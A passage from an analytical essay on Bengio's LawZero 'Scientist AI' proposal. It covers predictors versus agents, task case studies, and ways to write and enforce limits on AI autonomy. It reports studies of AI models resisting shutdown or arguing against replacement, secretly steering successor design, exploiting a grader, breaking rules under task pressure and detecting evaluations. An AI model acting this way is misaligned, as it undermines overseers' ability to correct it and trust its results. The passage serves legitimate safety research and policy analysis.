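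The same commenter described a spectrum on which a dangerous agent becomes more likely as training depends more on outcomes, measures them over a longer time, gives faster feedback, and rewards results that depend on more of the outside world. At one extreme would be a system that takes many actions per second and is trained on a company's share price over several years. At the other is a model scored only on its answers. Reinforcement learning for chat models is in between, because it rewards outcomes but mostly on short tasks with little connection to the outside world. The critic largely accepted this, but still thought LawZero drew too sharp a line and doubted that the safeguards would hold for superhuman systems.

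People also disagree about the middle of the spectrum. In a discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant argued that if training counts only what happens within a time T, seeking power helps only if it brings a benefit within T, so a short T gives a system little reason to seek it. Another participant replied that such training might still produce long-term aims by accident. The first agreed that it might, but thought this was a much weaker claim than that the approach was doomed.

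Another LessWrong commenter worried about computing power. With the same amount, training on predictions probably produces less agency than training on outcomes, but it may also produce less ability. If competition forces every developer to reach a certain level of ability, those who train predictors have to use more computing power, which could close the gap in agency. For example, if agency could be measured and each unit of computing power added one point of it to a predictor and three to an agent, a predictor that needed twice as much computing power as the agent would still be less agentic, but one that needed five times as much would be more agentic.

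Nobody has such a scale, so the size of this effect is unknown. But it makes the question of goals depend partly on capability. The worry would mostly disappear if a Predictor could match an RL-trained model with the same computing power, as Bengio hopes, but its simpler training would be much less reassuring if it needed ten times as much.

### Whether long tasks require wanting

Soares makes a more general argument for expecting goals, which is that skill at long tasks and behavior that looks like wanting are more or less the same thing. By "wanting" he means only that a system visibly keeps reaching the same result from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Building a large piece of software or running a business involves constant surprises, so a system that succeeds must keep returning to its target. If this is right, the idea of an AI that excels at such projects but wants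 nothing is close to a contradiction.

An AI's target may not be the one its developers chose. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people want things like good meals and friends, and they invented birth control. Soares expects trained AIs to end up with a similar mix of aims that only correlate with what their training rewarded. A system that is good at getting around obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

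One commenter asked for predictions that could prove Soares wrong, and offered some. They gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that judges preferred to typical published ones at least half the time. If that happened, they gave an 85% chance that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. In this view, persistence in long projects would come mostly from a scaffold that prompts the model to plan, criticize and revise. Another commenter replied that the bet couldn't settle much because nobody had defined "tool-like", which seems right.

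Agents have since become much better at long tasks, such as freelance projects. This fits Soares's claim, but it can't show whether the model itself wants anything, because these agents combine outcome-based training with a scaffold. If a scaffold runs a Predictor in a loop, the persistence could come entirely from the scaffold. The whole system would then want something in Soares's sense, even though the model inside it didn't.

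Researchers could test this by replacing the goal halfway through a project and deleting every mention of the old one. If the system starts working toward the new goal, the old one was only in the text, but if it keeps returning to the old one, part of that goal is in the model. Soares's argument may still apply to some of what happens inside a Predictor, since finding a proof with hundreds of steps is also a long task with many dead ends. But it is an open question whether persistence in looking for a proof leads to persistence in changing the world.

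### What experiments show about predictors

Most experiments on unintended goals use models that have already had outcome-based training, so they can't isolate what prediction alone produces. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the total.

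The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly design it to follow the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not the other.

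| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence that it had any tendency. The differences between the models are more informative. Training on documents about good AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices on both sets of questions, while training on documents about bad AI raised it only on the questions they covered. Some of the effect survived later training as a chat assistant. After that training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the covered questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about good AI. Oddly, the model trained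 on documents about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one after the chat training.

At the stage shown in the table, the models had only learned to predict text. They were in effect predicting what an AI assistant would do, and such predictions become dangerous when somebody uses them to decide what the assistant does. So a model can learn to make bad choices just from the text it is trained on. This supports LawZero's concern about imitation but doesn't test its remedy, because none of the models learned from data that separated claims from facts.

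Imitation can also produce something like self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned from example replies in which an AI argues against its own replacement because context and unfinished work would be lost. An AI auditor then tested the models in 36 scenarios, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10. In one that scored 8, a user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that the company keep it available during a migration. It didn't refuse the task or deceive anyone. The examples taught this behavior without any reward for staying in operation.

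Training on human approval may strengthen such behavior. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models with more of this training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Larger models also expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals. These were answers to questionnaires, though, and a model that picks the answer that avoids shutdown doesn't necessarily have a motive to avoid it.

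The research group Palisade tested agents' actions rather than their answers by giving them a task to finish in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Some agents interfered with the mechanism. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the rate reached 97% even with explicit instructions not to interfere. But *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes an objection by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who think the agents may have been responding to conflicting instructions. An agent told to finish its work and to allow a shutdown can't always do both.

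The rates Palisade measured also differed between companies' models, and xAI's Grok 4 resisted most. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) concludes that resistance comes from particular training choices and isn't inherent in language models. This is encouraging for Bengio, because developers can make other choices. But the tested models came from companies that use reinforcement learning, so the differences between them don't show what a model trained only to predict would do.

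*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* uses a role swap to avoid the problem of conflicting instructions. A model decides whether to approve a software upgrade, once as the system already in use and once as its possible replacement. It is biased if it invents drawbacks to switching when it is the system in use but dismisses the same drawbacks when it is the replacement. The test would also work well on a Predictor, since the probability that an upgrade is worthwhile shouldn't depend on which system is answering.

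Agents also break rules that get in the way of a task. In Jiang and Tang's *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), some agents had to plan a trip that only a flight could complete in time, under a policy that forbade flying. The agents should have refused, but under such pressure they tended to break the rules and justify it as helping the user. Better reasoning made the problem worse. In a preliminary test without such a direct conflict, agents followed fewer of their constraints when the task ran past fifty steps or the tools became unreliable.

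A Google DeepMind experiment had a similar result. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reported that 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures under instructions not to cheat. One found a way to exploit the grader, the trick spread within 27 minutes, and 14% of the agents cheated. About a quarter reported the cheating. Both experiments show what can happen when a rule makes a system's task harder to complete. A Predictor trained as LawZero proposes is not rewarded for getting a proof accepted, but a scaffold could put it in the same position by asking which action is most likely to get one accepted.

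Tests like these are harder to interpret if models can detect them. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models detected evaluations and adjusted their behavior, and some evidence that models may also be able to detect training. An honest Predictor might also infer that it is being tested, so a change in its answers matters more than the detection itself. Because the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, researchers could check for a change by asking it the same factual question many times, with and without signs of a test, and comparing the probabilities.

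### Results that would count against LawZero

Bengio and colleagues suggest several experiments, some of which would check whether the Predictor separates facts from claims. A tester could ask whether a drug is safe and whether its manufacturer would say so, then repeat both questions in other words and other languages. If the two answers always matched, even when the evidence contradicted the manufacturer, the Predictor would still be imitating. Testers could also read the Explainer's proposed reasons to see whether they refer to facts about the world or only to what people have said. LawZero also plans to adapt existing language models, which could give some evidence, although those models have already learned from text that doesn't separate claims from facts.

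To test the safety bound, Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with nearly the same loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it, because R describes networks before training, and hardly any untrained network has a loss as low as a trained one. Researchers could also check whether the gradients that guide training, or other quantities available during training, predict which Predictors are dangerous. If they do, training could favor dangerous Predictors by accident, and C might be large.

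Tice and colleagues' design would also make a good test of LawZero's remedy for imitation. Training each of their models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end GPU, which would cost about $50,000 at $2.50 an hour. LawZero could train two Predictors of that size on marked data and add documents about bad AI to only one. The extra documents might reasonably change that Predictor's forecast of what people will write about AI, but if they changed its estimate of whether deleting a hospital's records would harm patients, the marking would have failed.

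Self-fulfilling forecasts would test steering more directly. Researchers could simulate thousands of banks where a forecast of either a run or calm would come true if issued, making the run easier to predict at half the banks and calm easier to predict at the other half. They would train Predictors on fixed records from the simulation and let each one choose a forecast without a scaffold. If the Predictors consistently favored the more predictable outcome, and larger ones did so more strongly, consequence-invariant training would be failing to prevent steering.

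## Which valuable tasks need an agent

Putting a Predictor in a loop can make it do an agent's work, but many valuable tasks don't need the loop. A weather forecast, for example, is useful as soon as someone reads it. Converting a computer program takes more steps, because a person or an AI system has to run the half-converted program, find the errors and fix them before it is useful.

### Four properties of a task

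How much a task gains from an agent depends partly on how often new information has to change the plan. When someone debugs a program, for example, they use what they learn from each failed run to decide what to try next. A system that answers from a fixed input receives no new results to react to.

Whether a task needs an agent also depends on how quickly decisions must be made relative to the rest of the work. Suppose a job takes 200 steps, and a person needs five minutes at each step to read the AI's advice and carry it out. That adds about 17 hours. If each step otherwise takes a minute of computing, the job grows from about 3 hours to 20. If each step is a laboratory test that takes a day, the job grows from 200 days to just under 201.

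The number of dependent steps matters because a person can start 200 independent tests together and read all the results at once, but has to come back 200 times if each test depends on the one before.

The last property is how easily someone can check a finished answer. When checking is easy, people can leave an agent alone and reject a bad result at the end. Developers can also train agents automatically on such tasks, so agents tend to be better at them. But checking the answer doesn't reveal damage the agent did along the way, such as hijacking a hospital's computers to factor a number.

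The scores in this table are rough judgments. "Pace" means how much a person's delay would slow the whole job.

| Task | New information | Pace | Dependent steps | Cheap check | Gain from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Diagnosis | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Screening chemicals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Factoring a large number | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
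| Rewriting a large program | High | High | High | Medium | High |
| AI research | High | Medium | High | Mixed | High for running experiments, unclear for choosing them |

### Forecasts and protein structures

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, with a confidence estimate for each part. In 2022 its developers published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. People choose which proteins to study, check the doubtful parts in a laboratory and design drugs around the results. AlphaFold runs only when someone gives it a sequence, and the ability to act between requests would make it little more useful.

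Weather forecasting shows that a task doesn't need an agent just because each step depends on the last. GraphCast, which Lam and colleagues described in *Science* in 2023, predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses its own prediction as the input for the next six hours. A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these steps and less than a minute on one chip. No new information arrives between steps, so an agent would have nothing to respond to. Forecasters still decide whether to issue a storm warning, and officials decide whether to evacuate a town.

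Both systems support the optimists' case that non-agentic AI can be extremely valuable. But each answers one narrow kind of question, after someone else has worked out that the question is worth asking.

### Diagnosis and the laboratory

A doctor with a puzzling patient has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested its AI system, MAI-DxO, on this whole process instead of giving it all the facts at the start. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians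 47%.

MAI-DxO chose its own tests, so within the simulation it worked like an agent. In a clinic, it could recommend the next test and let a doctor order it. This would add only a minute or two to a wait for results that might take hours. But during a cardiac arrest, the doctor can't stop to read advice between steps.

A doctor could also use the Predictor to choose tests. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have disease X or disease Y. Test A comes back positive in 90% of people with X and 20% of people with Y. For test B, the figures are 60% and 50%. A doctor who runs test A and picks the likelier disease will be right 85% of the time, compared with 55% for test B. A short script can get those probabilities from the Predictor, do the arithmetic and recommend test A.

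Choosing one test at a time can miss pairs of tests that are informative only together, so a good script would have to consider sequences of tests. With ten possible tests, there are 30,240 sequences of five different tests, before counting the different results each test could give. Searching through them takes a lot of computing, but the search stays inside the computer and the doctor still orders the test.

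In some laboratories, machines also carry out the experiments that AI chooses. In *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020), a robot searched for better catalysts for producing hydrogen from water. Chemists chose the goal and the ten quantities that the robot could vary. An algorithm used the results so far to plan each batch of experiments, and the robot mixed and measured the samples. It ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with.

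The planning was fairly close to what Bengio has in mind. The algorithm estimated how well untried mixtures would work, and a fixed rule turned the estimates into the next batch. A chemist approving a batch every morning and evening would have made 16 decisions, each covering 43 experiments. But without the robot, someone would have had to prepare 86 samples a day. Most of the time saved probably came from automating the handling, which doesn't require a system that sets its own goals.

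Running a laboratory without human supervision is riskier when its results are hard to check. In 2023, an automated laboratory in Berkeley called the A-Lab reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists reexamined the data and concluded that none of the materials were new. The critics thought the A-Lab's software, which interpreted the X-ray measurements itself, had often done it badly, and running more experiments wouldn't have fixed that problem.

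### Proofs, factors and software

Mathematics involves long chains of dependent steps, but a computer can check a finished proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Genewein and colleagues list several AI results from 2026, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, can break down in finite time. They also mention a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and one batch of AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

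The most famous result came in November 2026, when a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. "Produced with AI" can mean anything from a mathematician asking for help with a few lemmas to a system searching by itself for weeks. Readers can't tell from the proof alone how much of the search people directed. To use it as evidence for either side, they would need to know who chose the strategy, who broke the problem into parts, and how often someone abandoned a line of attack that the AI would have continued.

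The division of labor is clearer in the search for elliptic curves of high rank, a measure of how rich a curve's rational solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) that the searches took their central idea from a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and extended it.

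Even a long autonomous proof search would be weak evidence that valuable mathematics needs agents with access to the world. A scaffold on an isolated computer could repeatedly query a Predictor for the next step most likely to lead to a proof and send that step to Lean. This loop could only write mathematics. Pessimists could fairly answer that it is still an agent in a small environment, but the size of that environment makes a big difference to safety.

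The factoring records of September 2026 required access to real machines. Much of internet security has relied on the difficulty of splitting a large number into two primes, and the public record for the RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3 with the company's agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on September 19 with Claude.

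The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. They didn't need a new factoring method, and anyone can check the result by multiplying two primes of about 135 digits each. A non-agentic model could have suggested the same code while Weis ran it and reported the errors. That would have been slower and much more tedious, but a month's delay wouldn't have changed the factors. An agent matters more when someone is trying to be the first to get a result, as the 16-day gap between the records suggests.

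Rewriting a large program is the clearest case for an agent. Jarred Sumner used Claude to port Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he reported that porting about 535,000 lines took 11 days with one engineer supervising. At a careful reviewer's pace of 500 lines an hour, reading that much code would take about 27 working weeks, so the engineer can't have read it all closely.

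Porting a program gives an agent constant feedback, because the new version has to compile and do what the old one did. If a person had to carry out every step, and the port took 20,000 commands that each took 30 seconds to copy, run and report back, the clerical work alone would take about 167 hours, or roughly four weeks of full-time work. The tests at the end are a good but incomplete check, since a program can pass them all and still contain a security flaw that nobody thought to test for.

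### AI research as the hardest case

AI research contains work of almost every kind in the table. Writing an experiment's code resembles the Bun port, running it takes expensive computers, and its benchmark score is easy to read. It may take a year to learn whether the experiment was worth running. The stakes are also higher than in most fields. Genewein and colleagues explain that if AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the rate of growth could keep rising, although bottlenecks might stop this at any point. Bengio and colleagues consider AI research particularly dangerous to give to agents, so they want Scientist AI to help with it.

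METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, based on how long it takes a skilled human, that the model should complete half the time. METR usually runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve to its success rate and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A long task in this sense is something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour math problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

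The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, the horizon would be around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

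The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Tenfold increases in the horizon also don't all represent the same progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

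METR also tested models on work that depends on judgment. When it asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies describe a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an automated "research intern" that can handle well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

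Real research tasks also look harder than benchmark tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's benchmark. At an 80% success rate, his figures put the models' time horizon at about 12 minutes in OpenAI's own work and 9 minutes in Google's. The benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

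Some of that gap may come from employees giving agents tasks that no system could finish, an objection Naam discusses. Still, an agent that finishes nearly half of its three-hour tasks can save a researcher a lot of time if its failures are easy to recognize. Otherwise, the researcher has to check all of the work.

### How much AI has accelerated AI research

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. A small METR team worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of a broad index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1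 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had about doubled on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

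Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, and it could publish its broad conclusions without restriction. The doubling is therefore credible as METR's honest judgment, but a reader who doubts it can examine little besides the benchmark index.

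Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of what is driving its AI progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. On November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

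These statements don't have to conflict. By recursive self-improvement, Kavukcuoglu meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. That help could be a major part of the work but only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, leaving the pace of progress unchanged. A company can also release models more often without making them better at a faster rate. An index measured over time is better evidence of acceleration than an executive's description of what contributed to it, though the pace could have changed in November, after the October figures.

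Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling each researcher's speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which algorithmic progress depends equally on labor and computing power for experiments. With computing power fixed, progress grows with the square root of labor, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labor. After accounting for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that Anthropic's AI may now be speeding up the company's researchers about tenfold.

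The same model gives a rough estimate of how an agent and a tool might differ. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and half writing code and running experiments. An agent that makes both halves ten times faster would speed up progress by √10, or about 3.2 times. With a tool that speeds up only the thinking, eight hours of work would take 4.4 hours, and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. The difference would be smaller if the tool also wrote code for people to run, as today's chat models can. METR's study can't replace these guesses, because Anthropic's researchers used agents and nobody measured how they would have done with advice alone.

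### Whether tools could deliver most of the benefits

Among the optimists, Aguirre claims that tools could give people almost everything they want, and Bengio is especially hopeful about medicine and science. His hope rests on an argument he makes with colleagues, that predictions are enough to design experiments, as with the two medical tests. They add that even a model of how people behave needn't be an agent. If discovery mostly requires knowing what to try next, a good enough predictor could do the hard part and people could do the rest.

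The usual reply is that people often have more good ideas than they can carry out. Genewein and colleagues mention a system in which AI agents compete to propose new uses for existing drugs. It can list candidates in an afternoon, but a hospital may need years to test one. Suppose a drug takes one year to conceive and nine to develop and test. A tool that cut the first year to a day would bring the drug to patients after about nine years instead of ten.

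An agent wouldn't get much further than a predictor in clinical trials, because it can't make patients recover faster or volunteer sooner. Better predictions can also reduce the number of trials needed for each approved drug. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If a predictor helped companies choose candidates with a 20% chance of success instead of 10%, they would need to test an average of five candidates per approval instead of ten. The same hospitals could then test twice as many successful drugs without an agent.

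The objection is much stronger when a computer can carry out the work. People already had the idea of rewriting Bun in Rust, and even with advice on how to do it, someone would still have had to write half a million lines of code. The same is true of a lot of AI research, where turning an idea into a working experiment can take days. The optimists' case is therefore stronger in medicine than in software, and tools would be a poorer substitute for agents in an economy that gets most of its new value from software.

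In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the speed-up that came with reasoning models in 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning needs something to reward, and it is much easier to reward passing a test than choosing a project wisely.

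If this gap lasts, agents will have their biggest advantage in coding, formal mathematics and similar work, while people keep deciding what is worth doing. That would leave a large role for systems that explain and advise. But the gap may not last. METR found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, and if a company can turn a vague goal into a series of tests, agents will be good at part of what was an open-ended task.

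### Repeating a major result without an agent

Researchers could test the optimists' claim by trying to reproduce a major result that an agent achieved, using a non-agentic system with people carrying out the work. The system would answer questions with predictions, code or advice. People would run every command, order every material and report every result. A second team would use an agent built on the same model, with the same computing budget.

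Three tests would cover much of the range: repeating the catalyst search with chemists or simple laboratory machines following the system's recommendations, factoring a new number of about 896 bits, and porting a program the size of Bun. Developing a new AI training method would be a harder fourth test. The model must not have seen the original solution to any of these tasks, or the test would only measure memorization.

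Both teams would record the calendar time, the hours people spent, the cost of wages and computing, and the quality of the final result. They would also log every time a person didn't follow the system's advice, because a good engineer who quietly fixed its mistakes would otherwise make the system look more capable than it was. Some of the people should have ordinary skills, since few companies could staff every project with someone like Weis or Sumner.

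If an approval rule or a tool made the catalyst search take nine days instead of eight, the added safety would easily justify the delay in that kind of work. If the port took six months instead of 11 days, few software companies would accept the delay voluntarily. The AI research case would be the most informative. Bengio's plan for safer AI development would look practical if the research took 10% or 20% longer, but if it took ten times as long, a lab using only tools could expect to fall behind within months.

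## Whether a shared limit on autonomy can be written, checked and enforced

A lab that expects to fall behind within months has little reason to give up agents on its own, but it might accept a limit that also applied to its competitors. Such an agreement needs a rule that separates permitted systems from forbidden ones, a way to find out who has broken it, and a penalty large enough to deter violations.

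### Where to draw the line

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) sort systems by how much the model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. One level up, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. Next, it picks a function to run and the inputs to give it. A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop, but can use only functions that people have supplied. At the top level, the model writes new code and runs it. The researchers, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, think nobody should build systems at this level, because the freedom to run any code could let a system override human control. They think risk rises at every level, but find semi-autonomous systems more acceptable.

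An advantage of this scale is that a programmer can usually place a system on it by reading the system's scaffold. But the scale puts any model that writes and runs code at the top, while the paper's text defines full autonomy as doing so "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents such as Claude Code write and run code, so whether the rule bans them depends on what counts as a predefined constraint. The rule bans almost no commercial products if any restriction counts, but it bans most coding agents if none does, including those that can only change a copy of one project.

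A hypothetical bookkeeping assistant provides a borderline case for comparing this line with others. It is built on a fairly small model that learned only to predict text. A short scaffold calls the model repeatedly through the night and gives it thirty fixed functions, such as reading invoices, emailing customers and paying bills of up to $1,000. Mitchell's line permits the assistant because it can't write code, even though it could empty the company's account in small payments.

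In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre draws the line at systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The assistant is fairly autonomous but does only one job, so it would probably pass. A regulator who looked at the model inside it might disagree, since the same model could answer questions about chemistry or law. This line best matches the systems that worry people most, and it doesn't restrict self-driving cars or protein models. But it needs thresholds for three properties, none of which has an agreed unit. Aguirre therefore also proposes caps on computing power, which is much easier to measure.

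Based on Bengio's account of where goals come from, an agreement could instead limit outcome-based training. The assistant would pass again, because its model was never rewarded for results. A model that learned to solve math problems by reinforcement learning would fail, even if people only asked it questions. The rule would also need to cover models trained on another agent's records, like the one from Shen and colleagues. Otherwise, a company could keep one forbidden model in a country outside the agreement and sell permitted models trained to copy its behavior.

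A limit on computing power is the easiest to write. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though this triggers extra duties rather than a ban. A hard cap would prohibit a very large Predictor even if it never acted on anything. A fixed cap also loosens over time as developers learn to get more capability from each operation.

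| Line | Bookkeeping assistant | Coding agent confined to a copy of one project | Very large Predictor that only answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy (Mitchell and colleagues) | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence combined (Aguirre) | Probably allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Outcome-based training | Allowed | Usually forbidden | Allowed |
| Computing power | Allowed | Depends on the model's size | Forbidden |

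All four lines allow the assistant, which is the only one of the three systems that can spend money. A rule about use would deal with the assistant better, for example by requiring a person to approve any irreversible payment or deletion. Such a rule would apply to whoever runs the system, not whoever builds it. The rule is easy to write, but millions of businesses could break it without anyone outside noticing.

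### What inspectors can see

A very large training run is hard to hide. Finishing a run of 10^27 operations in 100 days would take about 290,000 chips that each do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a small city. Electricity records, satellite images and chip sales would all reveal the site.

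Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The owner would keep records of every training run, and inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the owner which run produced each fingerprint. They could then repeat short stretches of training to check that the records are genuine. If one chip in a hundred is working on an undeclared run, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips.

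This only works for chips that inspectors know about, and it is better at revealing how large a run was than what the developer was trying to achieve. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to have the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. To enforce a ban on outcome-based training, inspectors would need to see the training code and the rewards, which companies regard as trade secrets.

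Turning an existing model into an agent takes far less hardware. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 13-billion-parameter model on old books took about 2 × 10^22 operations. Its later training on records of a software agent took about 10^20, which one H100 could do in three days. Even the $9,000 budget for Shen and colleagues' much stronger agent would pay for only eight rented chips for about 19 days at $2.50 an hour each. Satellites will not detect training on that scale, let alone a scaffold. A customer could put a Predictor in a loop the day after an inspector certified it.

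Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain both the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This is plausible for models that a few large companies host, because an auditor could search the logs for loops that run at machine speed. Customers could avoid detection by spreading their requests over several accounts, and many would object to an auditor reading their business data, but audits would at least make large violations riskier.

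An audit of hosted models can't reach a copy of published weights on somebody's own computer. Inspectors could therefore most easily check an agreement that covered the biggest training runs and hosts and left small agents alone. That might be enough to prevent the most dangerous systems, but it wouldn't do much to keep ordinary firms using tools, because they could run agents too small to be covered.

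### When breaking the limit pays

Let q be the chance that inspectors catch a violator, F the penalty, g the extra profit per month from breaking the limit, and T the number of months before they catch it. A breach is unprofitable if q·F > g·T. Since g is the autonomy premium measured in money, everything that makes agents more valuable than tools also makes the limit harder to enforce.

Suppose a company could earn an extra $20 million a month by running forbidden agents. Inspectors catch 60% of violators after six months, and the fine is $300 million. The expected fine is $180 million and the gain is $120 million, so the company is better off complying. Small changes are enough to reverse this:

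| Situation | Expected fine | Gain before detection | Does the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $180 million | $120 million | Yes |
| Autonomy premium doubles | $180 million | $240 million | No |
| Detection takes a year | $180 million | $240 million | No |
| Inspectors catch only 30% | $90 million | $120 million | No |
| Premium doubles, fine rises to $1 billion | $600 million | $240 million | Yes |

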